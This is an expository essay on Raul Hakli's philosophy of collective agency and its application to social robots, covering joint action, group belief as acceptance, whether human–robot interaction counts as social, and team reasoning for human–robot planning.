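# Raul Hakli on social robots, social interaction and collective agency

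## The theory of groups and joint action that Hakli starts from

Raul Hakli is a Finnish philosopher and computer scientist at the University of Helsinki. He works in social ontology, the philosophical study of what groups, joint actions and institutions are, and applies its theories to social robots, which are designed to interact with people. He took a master's degree in computer science at Helsinki in 1997, and his earliest papers listed in the bibliography dblp are about query languages for strings of text in databases. He then moved into philosophy, worked in the research group of Raimo Tuomela, a central figure in the study of collective intentions, and received a doctorate in 2010. According to the University of Helsinki's *People* page, he was a postdoctoral researcher in Johanna Seibt's group at Aarhus University in Denmark from 2013 to 2015, and there he began to apply his work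 on groups to robots. He helped organise the first Robophilosophy conference in 2014 and gave his first paper on robots there. Back in Helsinki, he formed the RADAR research group, which he leads with Pekka Mäkelä, a philosopher who works on collective responsibility.

Hakli's writing on robots relies throughout on a theory about people, which came out of a long dispute over what it is to do something together.

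### Three accounts of acting together

Philosophers disagree about what distinguishes a joint action from separate actions that produce the same result. Two neighbours who repaint a house together perform a joint action, but two strangers who each happen to paint half of it on the same day do not.

Michael Bratman answers that they have ordinary individual intentions, connected in the right way. Hakli and Mäkelä set out his conditions in *Planning in the We-mode* (2017). Each neighbour intends that they paint the house, and that they do so through both of their intentions and by way of sub-plans that mesh. Their sub-plans would not mesh if, for example, one planned to paint it white and the other green. Each believes that they will succeed if both intentions persist, and that each intention depends on the other's persisting. The intentions do depend on each other in this way, and all of this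 is common knowledge between the two. If the shared intention then leads to a painted house because each keeps adjusting to what the other does, they have painted it together. The underlying idea, which Bratman calls the continuity thesis, is that the step from one agent to several requires no concepts, metaphysics or norms beyond those that a single planning agent already requires.

The controversial part is the phrase "intends that they paint", since many philosophers hold that people can intend only their own actions. Hakli and Mäkelä find this problem less serious if we speak of plans, as Bratman does, because a person can naturally adopt a plan that includes steps for someone else. The person commits to carrying out their own steps, monitors the other person's, and may also be ready to help.

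Margaret Gilbert thinks individual intentions don't account for the rights people have against each other when they act together. If one neighbour climbs down the ladder at noon and goes home without a word, the other has a right to complain, not just a reason to be disappointed. Gilbert traces such rights to a joint commitment. In *Belief, Acceptance, and What Happens in Groups*, Gilbert and Pilchman contrast this with a personal decision, which a person can cancel just by changing his or her mind. People make a joint commitment when each openly expresses readiness to commit them all. After that, unless they have a special understanding, nobody can cancel it alone. Each party owes it to the others to act as the commitment requires, and each has the standing to rebuke anyone who doesn't. Gilbert thinks personal commitments can't produce these obligations, however well they fit together.

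Tuomela says the difference is the point of view from which the neighbours reason. A neighbour in the I-mode, his term for acting on one's own attitudes, asks "What should I do?", while a neighbour in the we-mode asks "What should we do?" *Cooperative Human–Robot Planning with Team Reasoning* (Hakli 2017) illustrates we-mode reasoning with a tower of bricks. A neighbour could reason the same way about the house: "We intend to paint the house; we believe that we will finish only if each of us takes a side; therefore I intend to paint the north side." The reasoning starts from what the group intends and believes, but it must end in one person's intention because only individuals can do the painting.

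Hakli lists three marks of the we-mode:

- **Group reasons.** The group's attitudes, above all its goals, are the members' reasons for acting.
- **The collectivity condition.** Necessarily, if the goal is satisfied for one member, it is satisfied for all. A goal of being home by six fails this test if one neighbour can reach it while the other is still on the ladder.
- **Collective commitment.** Each member has a commitment to the others to take part, typically because they decided on the activity together. In the I-mode people have commitments only to themselves.

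What Tuomela calls the pro-group I-mode lies between the two modes. A neighbour in this mode privately adopts the group's goal and pursues it as he would any goal of his own. He reasons that he intends to contribute to painting the house and that it will not get done unless he paints the north side, so he will paint the north side. Hakli grants that in simple cases the resulting action is the same as in the we-mode. He holds that in harder cases people in the pro-group I-mode fail to coordinate more often than people in the we-mode, who can use team reasoning. In team reasoning, each person works out which combination of actions is best for the group and then does his or her part.

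Several critics question Tuomela's distinction between the we-mode and the pro-group I-mode. Seumas Miller (2023), in *Joint actions*, doubts that Tuomela can draw it satisfactorily, and points out that if he cannot, the basic contrast between I-mode and we-mode is also in doubt, because the pro-group I-mode is a kind of I-mode. A reviewer of Tuomela's 2013 book *Social Ontology* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objected that it is misleading to call pro-group attitudes private, because they are already social: they depend on one another and make up cooperative activity. Kirk Ludwig, to whom Tuomela replied in *Response to Kirk Ludwig's paper*, argued that an account built from individual attitudes alone can satisfy all three marks.

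On the other side, Hakli, Kaarlo Miller and Tuomela argue in *Two Kinds of We-Reasoning* (2010) that mathematical results by the economist Michael Bacharach support the claim that the we-mode does not reduce to the I-mode. How far this tells against Bratman is unclear, as Hakli and Mäkelä acknowledge. Tuomela classes Bratman's theory as a pro-group I-mode account, but he argues against such accounts in game-theoretic terms, which Bratman avoids. A proof that players who calculate their best replies will sometimes fail to coordinate does not show that two neighbours with meshing plans and common knowledge will fail.

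### Groups as agents

Committees and companies hold views, pursue goals over years and survive the departure of their members, and many philosophers now say that such groups are agents. Hakli takes his conditions for agency from Christian List and Philip Pettit. An agent has states that represent how things are, states that motivate it, and a mechanism that uses both to produce action. A committee can meet all three conditions because it has views and aims, and its decisions lead its members to act.

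For Hakli, a group agent comes about when individuals change their standpoint from "I" to "we". He says it is "not an agent with a mind of its own". No super-agent controls the members, who remain autonomous, although they deliberate as if they were parts of something larger.

Hakli and Mäkelä lay out Tuomela's reasoning for this. Individual people have mental states that are about things in their own right, while a group's beliefs and goals are about things only derivatively, because the members collectively attribute those beliefs and goals to themselves as a group. Strictly speaking, the members are the only real agents and the group agent is a sort of fiction, but it has real effects because people who see themselves as a group behave differently.

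Hakli and Mäkelä see two advantages in Tuomela's account over theories on which having a mind depends only on how observers interpret one's behaviour. First, such theories risk circularity, because only a creature with a mind can interpret behaviour. Second, if the members of a committee have settled what it wants, an outsider's description of its goals can be right or wrong. However, Tuomela's account requires the members of a group agent to have minds in the full sense, which List and Pettit's three conditions alone do not.

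### What a group believes

If a committee has no mind of its own, it is unclear what people mean when they say that it believes something. On Hakli's account, the members must accept the proposition when they act as members. Like Gilbert and Tuomela before him, he denies that a committee's believing something means that most of its members believe it. In *Reasoning about collectively accepted group beliefs*, Hakli and Negri (2011) state that a belief shared by every member is neither sufficient nor necessary for a group belief.

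"Accept" is used here as a technical term from L. Jonathan Cohen, whose definitions Gilbert and Pilchman quote. To believe something is to be disposed to feel that it is true when one thinks about the matter. To accept it is to adopt a policy of using it as a premise in deciding what to do or think in some context, whether or not it feels true. A defence lawyer may believe that the client is guilty but decline to accept it while preparing the closing speech.

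Hakli and Negri borrow an example from Gilbert in which the same three people make up both the Food Committee and the Library Committee of a college. They accept that members of the college eat too much starch when they act as the Food Committee, but not when they act as the Library Committee. Suppose that none of them believes it. One thinks the diet is fine, another suspects that there is too little starch, and the third has never thought about it, but the college doctor is insistent and they all want to end the meeting, so they agree to report that there is too much. This is now the Food Committee's view. Its members must argue from it when they instruct the kitchen, and anyone who disputes it in a meeting has to add "speaking personally". When they meet the next day as the Library Committee to discuss fines, the claim is not one of the committee's views. None of them holds contradictory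 beliefs, because each uses the claim as a premise in one role and leaves it aside in the other.

This shows that the committee's view is not the belief of its members, but it could still be a belief of the committee itself. Hakli argues against that possibility in two papers, *Group beliefs and the distinction between belief and acceptance* (2006) and *On the possibility of group knowledge without belief* (2007). People cannot simply decide to believe something; someone who looks at a printed page believes there is print on it without choosing to. But a group forms its view when its members, or those with the authority to do so, agree to take a proposition as the view of the group, and Hakli sees "no necessary or conceptual obstacle" to their doing this at will. The Food Committee could have reported the opposite on the same evening with the same evidence. Hakli therefore concludes that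 a group's view is an acceptance rather than a belief.

Hakli concludes, according to his abstracts on PhilPeople, that groups can have knowledge without having beliefs, provided that knowledge can rest on acceptance. He also concludes that groups face a stricter standard of justification than a person who merely sees that it is raining, because anyone who adopts a view voluntarily must be able to give reasons for it, while an involuntary belief may be justified without them.

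### A logic of acceptance

Hakli and Sara Negri, a logician then also at Helsinki, developed a system for constructing proofs about acceptance, partly for computer programs that must reason about the commitments of other agents. They start from a logic by Emiliano Lorini and colleagues. Its basic formula, written here as A(g:i) p, means that the people in set g accept p as a group when they function together in context i. The Food Committee's situation is then written as A(123:Food) p together with not-A(123:Library) p. Belief does not appear in the formulas. In Hakli and Negri's system, a search for a proof either finds one or yields a counterexample, so the system can also show what does not follow. For example, a larger group need not accept what a smaller group within it accepts.

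They test the system on a known puzzle about voting, the discursive dilemma. Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. All agree that liability requires that the defendant did the act and had an obligation not to do it.

| | Did the act | Had an obligation not to | Liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
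| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The court finds the defendant liable if it votes on the two premises and draws the conclusion from them, but not if it votes on the conclusion directly. A logic that automatically treats every majority view as the group's view therefore leads to a contradiction, which Hakli and Negri derive in full. To avoid this, they treat majority rule as something a group adopts for the particular questions it has decided to vote on. They acknowledge that this does not resolve the dilemma, since the choice of what to vote on can still determine the verdict.

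A related problem concerns the meaning of "accept". Suppose that some members have authority to settle the group's view, and that they accept p while the others accept not-p. The group then accepts p. But the logic also contains the principle that members accept whatever their group accepts, so the dissenters now accept both p and not-p. Hakli and Negri attribute this contradiction to using "accept" both for voting for a view before the group has one and for standing by the group's view afterwards. A logic should model only one of these unless it has separate symbols for them or can represent change over time. On this distinction, a Food Committee member who votes against the report and later defends it to the kitchen has not contradicted himself.

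### The case for group belief

Gilbert calls philosophers who deny that groups believe "rejectionists", and argued against them in *Belief and acceptance as features of groups* (2002). In one of her examples, which she develops with Pilchman, one of six strangers in a train compartment remarks that it is stuffy and the others murmur agreement. They now have a collective view, but before that moment there was no group to will it into being. According to the argument, an acceptance has to be willed by the agent that holds it, so this collective view cannot be an acceptance. The argument is weaker against Hakli than it looks, because if a group agent is nothing over and above members who take up a common standpoint, their agreement is the only willing a group can do, and the passengers did agree.

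A second exchange concerns a couple who decide that they need to believe, as a couple, that their future is bright. Gilbert observes that this decision does not give them the belief, because they must still make a new joint commitment. Hakli's 2006 reply is that making one requires nothing special. Gilbert and Pilchman answer that the couple might be interrupted or change their minds. That is true, but people can also be interrupted before doing things that are plainly up to them. More interestingly, Gilbert and Pilchman suggest that the dispute is misplaced, because philosophers developed the concepts of belief and acceptance by studying individuals, and a group's view may be neither in those senses.

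In *On Behalf of Knowledge-First Collective Epistemology*, Simion, Carter and Kelp (2022) dispute both parts of Hakli's argument. They point out that people reach many of their beliefs by careful deliberation, so the fact that groups deliberate does not show that groups lack beliefs. This is right, but deliberating is not the same as choosing, since a person can weigh the evidence for a week and still not choose which conclusion convinces them.

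Their other objection is harder to meet. The crew of a ship coming into port may know, as a crew, the ship's heading and speed, although each sailor attends only to his own task and none has considered the question. The sailors haven't agreed on anything, so by Hakli's condition the crew accepts nothing and therefore has no group knowledge based on acceptance. Hakli could answer that the crew has only what logicians call distributed knowledge, which is whatever follows from the members' separate knowledge when it is combined. He and Negri had published a proof system for this notion in 2007. This answer would save his account of group views, but he would have to deny that the crew knows the ship's speed in the same sense that a committee knows what it has agreed on.

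Joint acceptance also has trouble distinguishing a group's beliefs from its lies. An essay on Oxford University Press's blog describes a tobacco company whose directors all believe that smoking is dangerous but, for the sake of profit, jointly accept that the company's position is that it is not. If group belief consists in joint acceptance, the company sincerely believes that smoking is not dangerous. Hakli does not equate acceptance with belief, but he too needs some way to distinguish a view that a group holds from one that it only professes. The requirement that a group be able to give reasons for its view might help if those reasons must bear on whether the view is true, since the directors' reasons concern only money.

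## Can an interaction with a robot be social?

Hakli's chapter in the proceedings of the first Robophilosophy conference, *Social Robots and Social Interaction* (2014), is about a conflict between philosophical theories of social interaction and how people think about what they do with robots. His example in his abstract for the conference booklet, Aarhus University's *Robophilosophy* (2014), is Gilbert's theory that every social interaction, even a conversation, requires a joint commitment that carries obligations.

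Suppose a visitor is talking to a robot at a reception desk, and the robot rolls away while she is speaking. On Gilbert's view, she would have a right to complain if a human receptionist walked off like this. She may be annoyed with the robot too, but it is hard to see how the robot could have owed her anything. Hakli thinks that commitments and obligations do not seem attributable to robots, at least for now. If Gilbert is right, the visitor was never in a conversation with the robot. But she may well think she was, because people sometimes regard their activities with robots as social interaction without believing the robots have every capacity that philosophers require.

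We have to reject either the visitor's view or the theory. In the abstract, Hakli names two choices that bear on which to reject, but doesn't take a side on either.

One distinction is between realist and ascriptivist views of what robots can do. Realists hold that a robot has a capacity or lacks it regardless of what anyone thinks, while ascriptivists hold that it has the capacity if people have good reason to attribute it to the robot. Ascriptivism alone would not remove the conflict, because Gilbert's condition still fails if the visitor does not attribute obligations to the robot.

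The other choice is what conceptual analysis is for. If it is meant to describe how people use the phrase "social interaction", the visitor's usage counts against Gilbert. If it is meant to pick out the activities in which people acquire rights against each other, a philosopher can keep Gilbert's condition and say that the visitor is speaking loosely. This choice matters more, because it determines whether the visitor's opinion is evidence at all.

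### What people do with robots

Hakli's argument depends on a claim about ordinary people, and a Finnish video study helps to test that claim. For *Situations of Group-Robot Interaction*, Jarske, Raudaskoski and colleagues (2025) filmed eight university students exploring Pepper, a humanoid robot. The students were taking a robotics course, had never met such a robot in person, and took part for extra credit. They came in groups of five and three during a session of about an hour in 2022. In the episodes the researchers analysed, Pepper was idling, meaning it reacted to some speech and movement but followed no script. The researchers collected ten episodes that involved a shift of gaze and present four in detail.

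Much of what the students said to Pepper was what the researchers call "robot speak", utterances meant to get a response. They compare this to pulling the lever of a slot machine. When one question failed, another student tried a simpler one, and a student who had found a question that worked told a newcomer to "ask if they're alive". Pepper's answer, "not the same way as you are", made the group laugh. Meanwhile the students kept up a commentary for each other, which the researchers call "framing talk". When Pepper did not respond to a question about where it was from, a student called Mia answered for it, "it's like, 'I don't know'", while looking at another student rather than the robot.

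So far this counts against Hakli's claim, because the social interaction was mostly among the students. But in one episode, Mia had leaned in close to Pepper's face to look for its cameras, and as she straightened up, its head turned towards her. She immediately stepped back and said "oh god sorry". Jarske and colleagues think the small movement made her see her inspection as an intrusion. People normally apologise to someone they may have wronged, so for a moment Mia acted as if she owed Pepper something. Within seconds she was joking that Pepper could not answer another student because she and Pepper were having eye contact.

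People in the study alternated between treating the robot as a partner and not doing so, but this does not show that they thought they were interacting socially with it. Jarske and colleagues note that Mia's remarks on Pepper's behalf do not reveal what she believes. The study also used a small and unusual sample of eight robotics students, with a researcher in the room. Unlike a robot with a modern language model, the idling Pepper could barely hold a conversation, but Jarske and colleagues expect gaze and other bodily cues to matter however well robots talk.

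Clark and Fischer (2023) argue in *Social robots as depictions of social agents* that people treat a robot as they treat a puppet or a ventriloquist's dummy, and do not take it to be a social agent. Someone looking at Michelangelo's *David* can think about a piece of marble, a statue, or a young man about to fight Goliath. Similarly, someone kicking a ball to Asimo, Honda's humanoid robot, can think about a machine, a prop that depicts a character, or the character itself. The person pretends to play with the character while knowing that Asimo is a machine.

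This would explain why people change their attitude so quickly. In one recording, a serving robot called Smooth brought water to three Danes and produced the word "Cheers!" One woman lifted her glass and replied, although the robot had no arms to lift one. She then turned to her companions and spoke in Danish, a language the robot had not used, which would have been rude in front of a person. Her companions did not play along with the robot. In other studies that Clark and Fischer cite, 97% of participants returned a greeting from the robot Robovie, as did 78% of people greeted by Smooth in a concert hall lobby, but only 40% of those greeted by a robotic wheelchair.

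The account also makes sense of some odd survey answers. After 90 children and teenagers each spent fifteen minutes with Robovie, 60% said it had feelings and 89% said a person could sell it. They may have been thinking of the character when asked about feelings and of the machine when asked about selling.

If Clark and Fischer are right, the conflict that Hakli describes largely disappears. A theatregoer who weeps for Ophelia does not believe that the actress has drowned, and a visitor who chats with a robot in the same spirit does not believe that she is in a conversation with it. Mia's apology seems to be a problem for their view, because it came too fast for her to have decided to pretend. Clark and Fischer can reply that audiences also have to imagine as fast as the actors speak, and do so more or less automatically.

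People may not all have the same attitude towards robots. Datteri (2025), in *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots*, distinguishes several views that people may hold about robots' minds, including realism, fictionalism and agnosticism, and recommends studying what people believe during the interaction. Clark and Fischer's theory fits the fictionalists, but a realist who greets Pepper is not pretending, so Hakli's problem remains in her case.

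### Whether social interaction requires commitments

Another response is to reject Gilbert's condition. The Finnish philosopher Arto Laitinen explores the thesis that norms are present throughout social life but need not take the form of commitments. People on a crowded train expect strangers not to read over their shoulders, although the strangers never agreed to this. If such expectations are enough, an exchange with a robot could be social without any joint commitment. Laitinen suggests that people have genuine normative expectations when they deal with robots. He also suggests that robots form a new category between persons and mere things, and that treating them fully as persons would be a category mistake.

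This removes only part of the obstacle. If we expect something of a robot in the way we expect it of a stranger on the train, we think the robot *ought* to do it, and anyone who doubts that robots can have obligations will doubt that it ought to.

In *The Sense of Commitment in Human–Robot Interaction*, Michael and Salice (2016) study a feeling that resembles commitment in the strict sense. A person has a strict commitment when she has assured someone that she will do something, the other has acknowledged this, and both know it. But people also feel committed without any such assurance. Two factory workers, Polly and Pam, smoke together on a balcony every afternoon until one day Polly does not turn up. They never agreed to meet, yet Polly may feel that she owes Pam an explanation. She will probably feel this more strongly after years of shared breaks than after weeks, and more strongly still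 if Pam has to climb five flights of stairs to reach the balcony.

Michael and Salice define this sense of commitment through expectations. Pam has a goal that needs a contribution from Polly. Pam senses that Polly is committed to the extent that Pam expects the contribution because her goal needs it. Polly feels committed to the extent that she is motivated by her belief that Pam expects it.

Engineers could make use of this feeling even if robots cannot make strict commitments. Michael and Salice consider the objection that they can't: a robot that always takes the option its program ranks highest cannot resist temptation for the sake of a promise, and if it is programmed to rank keeping promises highly, it seems to keep them because of the program and not because it promised. Michael and Salice set this objection aside without answering it. *(How) Can robots make commitments?* (2014),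 published in the same volume as Hakli's chapter, had already taken this pragmatic approach. A man who picks up a ball while tidying may feel obliged to play fetch when his dog runs over, although he would deny having promised the dog anything. Similarly, a patient might take her pills because she told a robot nurse that she would. A robot could strengthen such feelings through eye contact, or by adapting to its partner, as the museum guide robot Rackham did by waiting for visitors and matching their pace.

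This explains the visitor's annoyance at the reception desk without assuming that the robot has any obligations. It also weakens Löhr's (2022) more direct challenge to Hakli's premise. In *Robot rights in joint action*, Löhr uses imagined cases to argue that even robots without feelings can have entitlements against the people who work with them. If people readily sense commitments where there are none, their intuitions about such cases are poor evidence that robots have these entitlements. But Michael and Salice do not settle whether the visitor's exchange was social, because they leave open whether a person would be right to think that a robot can honour a commitment.

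### The social stance

In *What does it take to be a social agent?* (2020), the philosopher Víctor Fernández Castro, Hakli and the roboticist Aurélie Clodic, who had helped to design Rackham, approach the problem from the observer's side. They ask what kind of behaviour would justify calling something social, and do not mention joint commitments among their requirements.

They build on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguishes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. When we take the physical stance, we base the prediction on what the thing is made of, as when we expect a dry branch to snap when bent. When we take the design stance, we base it on the thing's purpose. For example, we expect a lift to take us to another floor even if we don't know how its motor works. When we take the intentional stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. For example,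 we expect a rabbit to run away because it believes we are a threat and wants to avoid threats.

Fernández Castro and colleagues add a social stance, in which one explains behaviour by norms, roles and institutions. Suppose a tired man hurries towards an office early in the morning, then stops at a red light. Explaining this by his beliefs and desires alone is awkward, since he seems to want neither to go to work nor to stand at the kerb. It is simpler to say that his job starts at eight and that people have to stop at red lights.

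A robot crossing a room towards the exit might come upon two people talking in the middle, with plenty of space between them. If it changes course and goes around them, an observer might suppose that it is following the norm against walking between people in conversation. If explanations of this kind consistently improve the observer's predictions, the authors say, we can consider the robot a social agent.

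They then list what a minimal social agent must be able to do:

1. It behaves in a way that observers can interpret as rationally motivated by beliefs, desires and intentions.
2. It identifies other agents and varies its behaviour in their presence.
3. It tends to engage in interaction with others and shows some interest in what they do.
4. It understands its own and others' behaviour in the light of social norms, rules and conventions, and changes its own behaviour to fit them.
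5. It evaluates actions by these norms and responds accordingly, for example by blaming, approving, asking for reasons or justifying what it did. Simpler responses, such as refusing to cooperate, also count.

The list leaves out consciousness, because it may not show in behaviour, and language, because many animals interact without it. It also leaves out the abilities behind human joint action, because other great apes are social but lack them. The authors want a concept that covers human beings, social animals and social robots.

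The list is more demanding than the test that precedes it, and the robot that makes a detour could pass the test without satisfying the list. The robot varies its behaviour around people and may be following a norm, so an observer who mentions the norm may well predict its behaviour better. But nothing in the example suggests that the robot seeks company, or that it would object if someone else barged between the speakers.

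The test is also unclear. The authors require in one sentence that reference to norms improve prediction, and in the next that it be essential. An engineer who knows that the software penalises paths between two faces can predict the detour without mentioning norms, so the norm may be a convenient summary for her, but it isn't essential.

The authors would not be troubled by the engineer, because they present the social stance as "a useful way of speaking". They choose to treat the stances merely as useful instruments, although Dennett has denied that his intentional stance is only that. They allow that being social may involve much more than behaving in a way that others can interpret as social, and that robots may produce such behaviour by mechanisms quite unlike human ones.

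They see practical advantages in this. Designers do not need to copy human psychology, and might build socially effective robots that do not draw people into emotional attachments. Users who understand the limited sense of "social" should be less likely to assume that a robot has feelings or a conscience. That may be optimistic, since Mia apologised to Pepper even while she was looking for the cameras in its face.

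### Social in the strict sense

Hakli is blunter in his "Social Bridges" talk, *Social interaction with robots*. He argues that robots lack the autonomy that moral responsibility requires, so strictly speaking they are not capable of social interaction with people. People can still coordinate with robots by attributing social capacities to them, so he allows taking them as partners "for instrumental purposes". He goes further in *Norms and commitments in human-robot cooperative interactions*, his abstract for a July 2020 symposium at the Collective Intentionality conference, where he says that robots are not subject to norms or obligations and are not proper objects of trust or proper participants in joint actions, even if their behaviour is equivalent to a cooperative partner's.

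The 2014 chapter, the 2020 paper and the "Social Bridges" talk are broadly consistent. The chapter raises the possibility that philosophers should reconsider their requirements, the paper describes a looser sense of "social" that robots might satisfy, and the talk keeps the old requirements for the strict sense. One can hold both that a robot is not really a social partner and that it is useful to treat it as one.

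The details fit less well. According to the paper, social agents recognise that norms apply to them. If robots are not subject to norms, as Hakli says in the July abstract, a robot could meet this requirement only by mistakenly believing that norms apply to it. Hakli therefore needs the paper's weaker version, on which an agent need only recognise when actions conform to a norm and regulate its behaviour accordingly.

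A bigger problem is that if a lack of moral responsibility rules out social interaction for robots, it also rules it out for dogs, chimpanzees and toddlers. Yet the paper aims to include social animals, and attributes "rudimentary social interaction" to minimal social agents. Hakli can answer that the talk is about the full kind of interaction people typically have with each other, but then he has given no reason to deny robots the lesser kind he grants to dogs.

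The philosopher Anna Strasser defends such a lesser kind. In *From tools to social agents*, she looks for the minimal conditions under which an artificial system could take part in a joint action. In *The AI-Stance*, a chapter in a volume that Hakli co-edited, Strasser and Wilby point to evidence that infants and animals can take part in joint actions although they lack the rich system of beliefs that some philosophers demand of agents. Strasser and Wilby conclude that such demands describe mature human agency, not joint action in general. On their view, a machine could be a partner in a joint action even though it has far less agency than the human and does not share her moral responsibility.

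Strasser and Wilby also think that Dennett's stances fit such machines badly. People who take the intentional stance attribute too much to the machines and are tempted to hold them responsible, while those who take the design stance attribute too little, because the machines act in rational patterns within the domain they were built for. Strasser and Wilby therefore place their "AI-stance" between the two, whereas the social stance goes beyond the intentional stance by adding norms to beliefs and desires.

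Their point about domains raises a practical difficulty for the social stance. A robot that goes around two people talking might drive straight between two who are signing. An observer who assumed it understood the norm would predict its behaviour wrongly, and would do better to ask what its designers had trained it to detect.

The deeper disagreement is over whether social descriptions of machines can be correct or are only convenient. Strasser and Schwitzgebel, in *Quasi-Sociality*, suggest that exchanges with language models may be neither mere tool use nor proper social interaction. In slides on the same idea, Strasser (2024) holds that a machine can have features that make social reactions to it "more than just metaphorically apt". Hakli and his co-authors claim only that social descriptions are convenient. But describing a robot in terms of norms will keep improving predictions only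 if something in the robot reliably responds to what the norms require, and Strasser could say that this responsiveness is the kind of feature she has in mind.

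## How a robot could plan as part of a team

A robot that builds something with a person has to decide which steps to take itself and which to leave to her. Hakli proposes a method for this in *Cooperative Human–Robot Planning with Team Reasoning*, published online in 2016. The method uses team reasoning, which Bacharach and his fellow economist Robert Sugden developed to explain how people coordinate. Hakli extends it from single actions to whole plans and applies it to robots.

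### Who takes the first brick

In Hakli's example, a human and a robot want to build a tower with the bricks in the right order and a pyramid on top. One of them has to place the first brick while the other waits. Both can reach all the blocks and see what the other is doing, but each would like to do as little as possible. The payoffs are as follows, with the human's first:

| | Robot takes | Robot waits |
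|---|---|---|
| **Human takes** | 0, 0 | 1, 4 |
| **Human waits** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

The worst outcome is that both reach for the same brick. If both wait, the tower doesn't grow, but they waste no effort and one of them may act on the next turn.

Suppose the human and the robot each look for the best reply to whatever the other might do. If the robot takes the brick, the human gets 4 by waiting and 0 by taking. If the robot waits, she gets 2 by waiting and 1 by taking. She does better by waiting in both cases, and so does the robot, whose payoffs mirror hers, so both wait. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a combination of actions from which neither can gain by changing its own action alone. If they took turns instead, each would average 2.5 over two bricks rather than 2.

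An obvious remedy is to give them the same preferences. Suppose they agree to rate each outcome by how good it is for the pair, and that the human is closer to the brick, so it costs the pair less if she takes it. Each cell now needs only one number:

| | Robot takes | Robot waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Human takes** | 0 | 4 |
| **Human waits** | 3 | 2 |

Hakli does not offer a general way to arrive at such numbers. One method he mentions is to add up the individual payoffs, but here the total would be 5 whichever of them took the brick, and the human's position breaks the tie.

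If we leave aside random choices, the new game has two equilibria. The payoff is 4 when the human takes the brick and the robot waits, and 3 when the robot takes it and the human waits. If either of them alone switched, the payoff would fall to 0 if both then took the brick, or to 2 if both waited. The first equilibrium is better for both, but best-reply reasoning does not lead them to it. Each can conclude only that it should wait if the other takes the brick and take it if the other waits.

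Each might try to guess what the other will do. The following calculation is not in Hakli's paper. Let p be the robot's estimate of the probability that the human takes the brick. Waiting is worth 4p + 2(1 − p) to the robot and taking the brick is worth 3(1 − p), so it should wait if it thinks she is at least 20% likely to take it. Let q be her estimate of the probability that the robot waits. Taking the brick is worth 4q to her and waiting is worth 2q + 3(1 − q), so she should take it if she thinks the robot is at least 60% likely to wait.

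Each can now choose an action given a guess about the other, but still needs a way to form that guess. If each thinks the other is equally likely to take or wait, the robot waits because 50% is more than 20%, and the human waits because 50% is less than 60%. The tower makes no progress, although they now want the same thing. If each reasons one step further and foresees that the other will wait, both reach for the brick and get 0. One step after that, both wait again. Two agents who start from even odds and reason equally far never reach either equilibrium.

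### Choosing as a group

Team reasoners start from the four combinations. They intend to do what is best for the group, which here is for the human to take the brick and the robot to wait. The robot therefore concludes that it will wait, and the human that she will take the brick. Neither has to estimate what the other will do, but each assumes that the other reasons in the same way.

They could not get the same result by caring more about each other. Colman, Pulford and Rose (2008) show why in *Collective rationality in interactive decisions*, using a simpler game called Hi-Lo. Two players choose High or Low without communicating. They get 2 each if both choose High, 1 each if both choose Low, and nothing if their choices differ. High seems the obvious choice, but each player has a reason to choose it only if the other will. Suppose a player gives her own payoff a weight of 60% and her partner's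 a weight of 40%. Their payoffs are always equal, so two High choices are still worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 2 = 2 to her, and every other payoff also stays the same. Such weights would leave the numbers in the second brick table unchanged too.

In *Two Kinds of We-Reasoning*, Hakli and colleagues present Bacharach's theory and Tuomela's distinction between the I-mode and the we-mode as complementary, with Tuomela's theory supplying the concepts. They compare two patterns of reasoning. A player who starts from "We intend to maximise group utility", and sees that both players choosing High does this best, can conclude that she will choose High. If she instead starts from "You and I intend to maximise group utility" and considers her partner's options one by one, she learns only that she should match whatever her partner does.

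Kirk Ludwig objected that the first argument works just as well if it starts from "You and I intend", so it does not need a group agent. In *Team Reasoning and Group Agency*, a talk given that April, Hakli (2016) concedes that the original wording was misleading and offers a different argument. People intend to do things, such as have lunch together, rather than to maximise utility. Two people may have a choice of two places for lunch and both prefer the same one, but each can choose only where to go individually. Hakli thinks that choosing the combination in which both go to the better place requires a "we", so each person has to reason from the group intention "We will both go there" to "I will go there".

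This supports the view that team reasoners choose between combinations. A robot may not need any idea of "we" to do so, since a program can rank the four combinations of taking and waiting, pick the highest and carry out its own part. Hakli discusses 1996 work by the computer scientist Craig Boutilier, who treated a team as a single agent looking for the policy with the highest joint utility. Hakli's conclusion for robotics is suitably limited. Engineers do not have to build an extra agent for the group, but if they want a robot to reason explicitly about intentions, it must be able to represent the group's intentions as well as those of individuals.

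### From one action to a whole plan

Building a tower takes several actions, and *Planning in the We-mode* extends the idea to such sequences. Hakli and Mäkelä argue that groups, like individual people, need plans because they have limited time and cannot reconsider everything at each step. They find Tuomela's theory incomplete because it explains how members choose the group's next action but not how a group such as a company pursues an aim over years.

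Hakli and Mäkelä find the opposite gap in Bratman's theory of shared plans. Suppose two people have agreed to paint a house red and to meet there at 9:30, each with a can of paint. At nine o'clock, in different shops, they realise they never chose between oil and latex paint, which don't mix. They can't reach each other, but both know they have a policy of favouring oil paint when they decide together. Team reasoners would both buy oil. Hakli and Mäkelä argue that Bratman's planners may be stuck, because he describes such policies as guides to deliberating together and each planner is now deliberating alone. They accept that Bratman could solve this by adding team reasoning to his theory.

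Hakli and Mäkelä think planning and team reasoning have the same structure. In both, an agent chooses an action because it is part of the best combination of actions, either over time in planning or across people in team reasoning. The philosopher Paul Weirich rejects this because he thinks a step in a plan is rational only if it is the best thing to do at that moment, counting the future gains it makes possible. Even if Weirich is right about what makes an action rational, a robot with limited computing time still needs a procedure for deciding, and he allows that agents with limited powers may deliberate about plans.

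Hakli's planning method has five steps:

1. The members agree on how to rate plans. They might count the time or effort a plan takes, its chance of success, or whether it respects social norms. For a robot that assists elderly people, comfort and easily understood movements matter more than efficiency.
2. They find the best plan for the group and commit themselves to it. This includes putting the tasks in order and assigning them in the way that is best for the group.
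3. Each member derives his or her own part from the group's plan.
4. Each works out the details of that part and checks that it still fits with the others.
5. They carry out their parts, watch each other, help where needed, and plan again if something goes wrong.

The second step is the hardest, because the number of possible plans is infinite. Members who search separately must also consider the same plans, or they may settle on different ones. Hakli suggests that they start with the shortest plans and, once they find one that works, compare it only with others of the same length.

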